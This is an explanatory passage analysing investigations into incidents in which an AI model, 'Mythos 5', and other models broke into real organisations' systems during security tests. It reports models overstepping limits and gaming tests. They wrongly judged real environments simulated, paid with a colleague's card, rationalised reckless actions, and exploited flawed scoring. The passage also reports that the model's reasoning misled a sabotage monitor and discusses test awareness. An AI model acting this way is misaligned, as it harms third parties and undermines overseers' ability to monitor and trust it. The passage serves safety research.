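If Mythos 5 represented the internet as real without saying so, its activations might show it. The investigators applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, to the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the description contained a signal that the environment was real. The investigators checked that the surrounding text did not mention reality or question the simulation, since an NLA can pick up such wording.

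A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It registered words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in matched comparison sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such words.

The investigators also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these (about 4%), repeated descriptions consistently pointed to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign reading is that the descriptions may only summarise the text, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

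The 44 "real" signals may also have an innocent explanation. One description says a real payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked, not that the model judged it to be on the real internet. Anthropic also gives no comparison figure for the NLAs, such as how often they produce the same signal when a model really is in a simulation. NLAs are known to invent details, and even an accurate description would not show that the doubt influenced what the model did.

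Earlier findings make unspoken awareness somewhat more plausible. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 before the incidents came to light and reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal readings indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. For the incident itself, Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive of a mismatch between what the model said and its internal state.

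### Searching the training

Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It found milder examples during reinforcement learning, such as a model breaking a rule because the tests would not check it. The share of Mythos 5 training episodes with such reasoning was 3.4% early on, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. The share should have risen if the rewards had directly encouraged this reasoning.

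A flat or falling rate does not fully rule out training as a cause. Rewards could strengthen a more general habit, such as persistence, that leads to biased reasoning only when a task has no legitimate solution. Anthropic is also unsure how closely the mild examples relate to the incident.

One group of episodes is closer to the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. Many of these tasks were faulty and could not be completed as intended. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Anthropic suggests that training mostly on simulations may have biased its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. The behaviour became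 rarer during Mythos 5's training too, although it remained more common than in most recent models.

The best evidence about a remedy comes from a partial retraining. Anthropic has developed training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Starting from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a new version with more of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10:

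| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway copy | About 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | About 4.1 |
| Version with more alignment tasks | About 2.8 |

Both versions continued from the same copy, so they share all earlier training. The comparison supports a causal claim about the extra tasks. However, Anthropic reports only one such version, and otherwise identical training runs can end differently by chance.

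Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks. It released a version without them instead, because employees found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. Comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of the tasks, because the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

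Biased reasoning also doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's unusual behaviour. On the same scale, older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, slightly worse than Mythos 5. Yet in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and no other model exceeded 39%. Something else, perhaps recklessness or greater skill at getting round obstacles, must explain much of that difference.

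### The model that stopped once

A second incident looked much more reassuring. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack.

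When the investigators reran the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. A reader of the original transcript alone would have thought the model more restrained than it usually was.

The real name still mattered, because the model never stopped when the investigators replaced it with a fictitious one. If we take these rates at face value, Tian and Pearl's formulas give a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.055, which means the name was needed for the model to stop but was seldom enough. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real made it stop every time, while a neutral opening raised the stopping rate to 14%. In this model, the written conclusion about whether the situation was real could clearly control what the model did.

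The 5.5% figure does not settle how a longer run would end. If every ten actions brought a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions in

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of runs. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a model that continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The research model's reasoning was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. During its long deliberation, it treated 31% of the evidence as real, while fresh copies judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. When the investigators described this pattern and asked the model whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. The question was leading, so this is weak evidence of insight. But Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own transcript.

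In the most useful rerun, the investigators added an instruction that the research model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, so the lack of an acceptable way to stop was an important part of the cause. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a real organisation's machine.

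### Which evidence deserves the most trust

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about reruns and internal readings, which are sensitive to the details of how researchers do them and leave more room for interpretation.

The investigation gives reasons to doubt this ranking. Reading Mythos 5's reasoning led Anthropic to the wrong conclusion in July. The same text also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning and left the commands and results. The answers changed with the timing, with supposed privacy and when a summary replaced the transcript.

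The reasoning was still indispensable because it showed which questions to ask and contained remarks that nobody would have thought to look for. In five places, Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet and remarked that its next step would succeed either way. These remarks suggest that it was generally indifferent to whether the internet was real, but none of the steps was itself harmful, so they do not prove that the indifference extended to harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated AISI's incident, similarly write that it is unclear how to verify a model's reasoning or answers, but that they could not have understood the incident without analysing the reasoning.

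Anthropic is right to be cautious about the exact percentages from reruns. Another Claude model invented the results of commands in the longer reruns, language models graded most of the outputs, and the investigators could not check every grade by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts every percentage, but it should distort both sides of a comparison in much the same way. Anthropic makes the same point and says it is most confident in graded results that compare conditions, such as those from reruns.

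Reading a model's written reasoning is a good way to determine what it considered or claimed. Comparisons between reruns were more informative about what caused its behaviour, and they provided the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The internal readings were the least useful for both purposes, because they agreed with the other evidence but could not have established anything without it.

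### Better training or awareness of being tested

AISI's incident was separate from the ones Anthropic found in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. AISI was also more cautious than Anthropic in describing what the model believed. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers said in August that they were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

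Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October on the same day as AISI's investigation, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's reruns from the middle or later stages of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord 2% of the time. In a separate test with added evidence that the targets were real people, it stopped 5% of the time. This tendency to continue resembles the momentum in the earlier incident.

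Newer models did much better in simulated tests based on the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which a model had failed at a security exercise and could try to attack an unrelated software project instead. Anthropic's September assessment used capture-the-flag tasks that combined behaviour from AISI's incident with behaviour from Anthropic's own.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
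|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity or deceiving someone, and because the program running its tests was set up to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5's rate was far higher than those of the newer models in both sets of tests.

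According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Anthropic's partial retraining supports the first explanation, because it changed the training while keeping the model's earlier history the same. However, the experiment measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, and the version trained on more alignment tasks might also have become better at recognising such scenarios. The newer models usually gave harm or the limits of the task as their reason for not attacking. A well-trained model would give these reasons, but so would a model that suspected someone was checking its conduct.

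On the second explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. The newer Claude models scored much higher on both measures of awareness. But this correlation comes from a handful of models that also differ in many other ways, so it cannot establish that awareness caused the restraint.

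Two kinds of awareness complicate the comparison. A model is probably more willing to attack targets it thinks are fake, but it probably also behaves better when it thinks someone is testing its alignment. In Anthropic's tasks, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said they believed the environment was simulated, which it was. On the real internet, they might take such actions less often if they recognised that it was real, or more often if the task did not make them think of an alignment test.

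Low attack rates can also reflect a lack of opportunity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's scenarios, but according to its reasoning, this was mainly because of practical obstacles. It might have tried if delivering the code had been easier.

Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by steering a newer model away from the idea that it is in an alignment test and running the same scenarios again. If attacks became much more common, awareness of being tested would explain much of the improvement, though researchers would need to check that the steering had not simply made the model worse at recognising harm. If attacks stayed rare, better training would be the more likely explanation.

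### Independent review

Most of the evidence about Mythos 5 comes from the company that made it. AISI provides a partial check, since it investigated a different incident and also found reasoning that favoured completing the task. But the two organisations shared findings while they worked, and AISI had no detailed information about the model's training.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents in its own tests. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

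Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August after they came across overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different subject, Anthropic's August report. The reviewers relied only on that report and did not have the access promised for the incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions.

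OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, internet access had been left open by mistake. When Anthropic re-created a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of its production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs.
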